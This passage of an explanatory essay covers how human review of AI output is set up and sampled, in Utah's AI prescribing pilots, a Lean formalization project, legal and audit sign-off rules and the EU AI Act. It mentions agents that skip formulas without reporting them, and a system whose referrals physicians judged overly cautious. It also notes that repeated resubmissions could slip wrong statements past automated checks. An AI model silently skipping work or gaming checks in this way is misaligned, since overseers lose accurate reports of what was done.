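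A sample's results apply only to the kind of items it was drawn from, so a company that switches to a new AI model, or starts using its current one on a new kind of contract, has to sample again.

### Utah's acne pilot

A medical pilot in Utah uses most of these methods. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company Nolla Health began a one-year trial on 5 October 2026. Its AI system assesses mild to moderate acne from a questionnaire and photographs, and prescribes treatment without an appointment.

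The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the limits. The system can prescribe only low-risk treatments that go on the skin. Fixed rules called hard stops block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Human review then loosens in three stages, as Nolla described them in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

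| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of each month's prescriptions, plus every case with a side effect or a referral |

According to KSL, the second stage covers the next 500 or so patients, which would bring the total to about 600. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events, no missed hard stops and written approval from the state. A serious adverse event at any point returns the system to full physician review.

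The first 100 patients can show whether the system is roughly as good as the company expects. If the physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the long-run agreement rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. Agreement also doesn't show that a prescription is correct, because physicians who see the system's prescription first may accept one they would not have chosen.

The safety target is much easier to meet. Zero serious adverse events in 100 patients suggests a true rate below 3%, and zero in 500 suggests a rate below 0.6%. Serious reactions to acne creams should be far rarer than either rate. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no serious harm in 500 patients. In the first stage, the two physicians can also stop a dangerous prescription, so the outcomes measure the system and the physicians together.

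Hard stops have a similar problem, because only patients who should trigger a stop can show whether it works. If five of the first 100 patients are pregnant and the system stops all five, the true miss rate for pregnant patients could still be as high as 45%. Staged cases would be a better test. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tried the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those trials could be stronger evidence than anything the pilot produces, but the article doesn't include their results.

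In the third stage, the usefulness of the monthly 10% sample depends on the number of prescriptions. If there are 1,000, reviewers check 100, and finding no errors is enough to rule out an error rate above about 3%. A sample of four from 40 prescriptions rules out very little. Requiring a minimum number of reviews would be safer than requiring a percentage. Reviewing every side effect helps catch errors that patients notice, but a patient whose rash was never acne may stop using the app without reporting a problem.

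An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions, shows how much an agreement rate depends on how it is calculated. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, over the first five months, the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. A second physician then reviewed only the cases the first had not approved, which could raise the rate but not lower it. The rate rose to 97% when approval by either physician counted as agreement.

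The physicians also judged 31% of the system's clinical referrals overly cautious. A co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would save physicians time, but some of the extra approvals might be wrong, so the company would need to measure agreement again.

Utah has since tightened one of Doctronic's conditions. Previously, the system could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 for each of the 191 drugs on the list. Now each group of medicines must reach its own 250 prescriptions, which gives far better evidence about the groups that physicians seldom prescribe.

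### Exceptions that only a person can approve

A company can also control what an AI system has permission to approve. An October 2026 project by Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, uses AI agents to translate a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean, the proof-checking language. As with the Erdős problems, a translation may not match the original, so the project puts each statement through three further checks:

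- model judges compare it with the original, both directly and after another model has translated the Lean back into English;
- ordinary software puts numbers into the formula and tests whether it holds;
- ordinary software looks for empty statements, such as those with contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows.

When a statement fails for a simple reason, such as a wrong sign, an agent corrects it and runs the checks again. Harder cases go on a list for people to review, but other agents first fix what they can and write an analysis of the rest. Only a person can mark a statement as verified when it fails the checks, for example because the reference work contains a misprint and the Lean version correctly differs from it.

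Every formula must either pass or appear on a list with a reason, because agents working alone sometimes skip one without reporting it. The agents have so far stated 1,326 of the book's 8,833 numbered equations in Lean. Of these, 1,142 have complete proofs but only 641 count as verified, so at least 501 have a valid proof of a statement that might not match the book.

The checks are deliberately strict. Mei and Douglas tested them on 471 statements, many of them from the project and some deliberately wrong:

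| | Incorrect statements accepted (of 289) | Correct statements flagged (of 182) |
|---|---|---|
| All three checks | 5 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 28 | 32 |

The combination let through 23 fewer errors but raised 50 more false alarms. Mei and Douglas find this acceptable because agents deal with many of the false alarms. If every flag went to a mathematician, the extra strictness might not be worthwhile.

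Using different kinds of check can help because they miss different things. In a separate set of graduate-level problems, the checks flagged 195 statements, and the model judges had passed 44 of them. One of the 44 was that a certain error is never more than some fixed multiple of z². For one ordinary function, the error is z itself, so the multiple has to be at least 10 at z = 0.1 and at least 100 at z = 0.01. It keeps growing as z shrinks, so no fixed multiple works. The judges accepted the Lean version because it faithfully translated the false claim, and only trying numbers exposed the fault. The benefit was smaller on a set of undergraduate problems, where the two software checks added only five flags to the judges' 203.

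Mei and Douglas argue that letting agents make corrections does not reduce reliability, because every corrected statement goes through the checks again. This argument is less convincing when an agent tries many times. If the checks accept 5% of wrong versions, an agent that submits five different wrong versions has about a 23% chance of getting one through. A person could use the project's log of corrections to sample the statements that took several attempts.

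Similar permissions would suit a ledger. An AI system could correct a mistyped date and resubmit the entry, but only an accountant could post an entry that still fails a check.

### Work that a person must sign

Some work needs a qualified person no matter how accurate the AI system is, because the law or a profession's rules make that person accountable for it.

The main guidance for American lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate does not necessarily have to read every contract in the full set. But before filing anything with a court, a lawyer must review its analysis and citations. The opinion is advisory, but courts and state regulators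 can punish lawyers under their own versions of the rules it interprets.

The English High Court reached a similar conclusion in *Ayinde v Haringey* in June 2025, when it dealt with two cases involving false citations. In one of them, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that lawyers who rely on somebody else's research have the same duty. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure this happens.

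Auditors and tax preparers sign for work they have not checked line by line. In the UK, the partner in charge of a company's audit signs the report in their own name on behalf of the firm. In the US, the firm signs and names the partner in a public filing. The signed opinion is that the accounts are free of material error, and auditors normally reach it by testing samples.

A paid tax preparer in the US must sign the return and can usually rely in good faith on the client's figures, but has to ask about any that look wrong or incomplete. If the warehouse company deducts a $900,000 salary without substantial authority or proper disclosure, a preparer who knew or should have known about the problem can face a penalty of the larger of $1,000 or half the fee for the return.

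Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), interpret and override the output, and stop the system. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output, but when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

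Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but it was postponed by an amending law, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Those uses include deciding who gets credit and helping judges research the law, but not ordinary bookkeeping or a law firm's drafting tools. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to VdA.

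### Accountability without scrutiny

The argument for requiring a person is that somebody must answer for the work. Professionals can be sued by clients and lose their licence, so they have a reason to insist on good evidence before signing. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, argued against Utah's renewal pilot in Fortune (2026) on the grounds that medicine involves "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as arriving at an answer. Cohen similarly argues that when a tax figure is wrong, the UK tax authority pursues the taxpayer and their accountant, not the software company.

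Besides a personal signature, an agreement with the state can secure this. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output. A patient can therefore hold the company responsible as well as the physician.

The objection is that people sign without checking. *AI in practice* (Menzies, 2026) describes *Cork v Smith*, an English insolvency case in which a firm applied to transfer appointments from one insolvency practitioner to another and to release the first from liability. The judge asked which rule allowed the release. A junior solicitor asked an AI tool, which produced invented wording for a rule, along with a warning that it should be verified. The wording went into a letter to the court unverified. When the judge challenged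 it, the junior used the tool again to write a second letter, which described the invented text as a summary of several rules. More senior colleagues had approved both letters without adequately checking the law. The court found that the firm had misled it twice, though not deliberately.

The duty to supervise helped with accountability afterwards, since the court could identify who was responsible and the matter had already gone to the solicitors' regulator. But it did not work as a preventive check, because the seniors' approval did not stop either letter.

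Low pay and heavy workloads can make professionals more likely to sign off on work they haven't checked. Someone who gets $50 for a sign-off that would take three hours to do properly has a strong reason to skip the checking, especially if errors are seldom discovered. A firm can reduce this risk by limiting how many items one person signs in a day, planting occasional errors, and recording which sources the signer opened. A record that somebody clicked "approve" does not show that they checked the work. Cohen recommends asking the software supplier to show which rule produced one real entry and what evidence the rule used.

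In the last stage of the Utah pilot, every prescription will still go out under a physician's licence, but physicians will review only about a tenth of them, apart from cases involving side effects or referrals. This role is close to an auditor's, and it can be reasonable if the physician has a say in the system's rules, sees the results of each month's sample and can halt prescribing when they are bad. A physician who only lends a licence number would be liable for prescriptions they had no real way to control.
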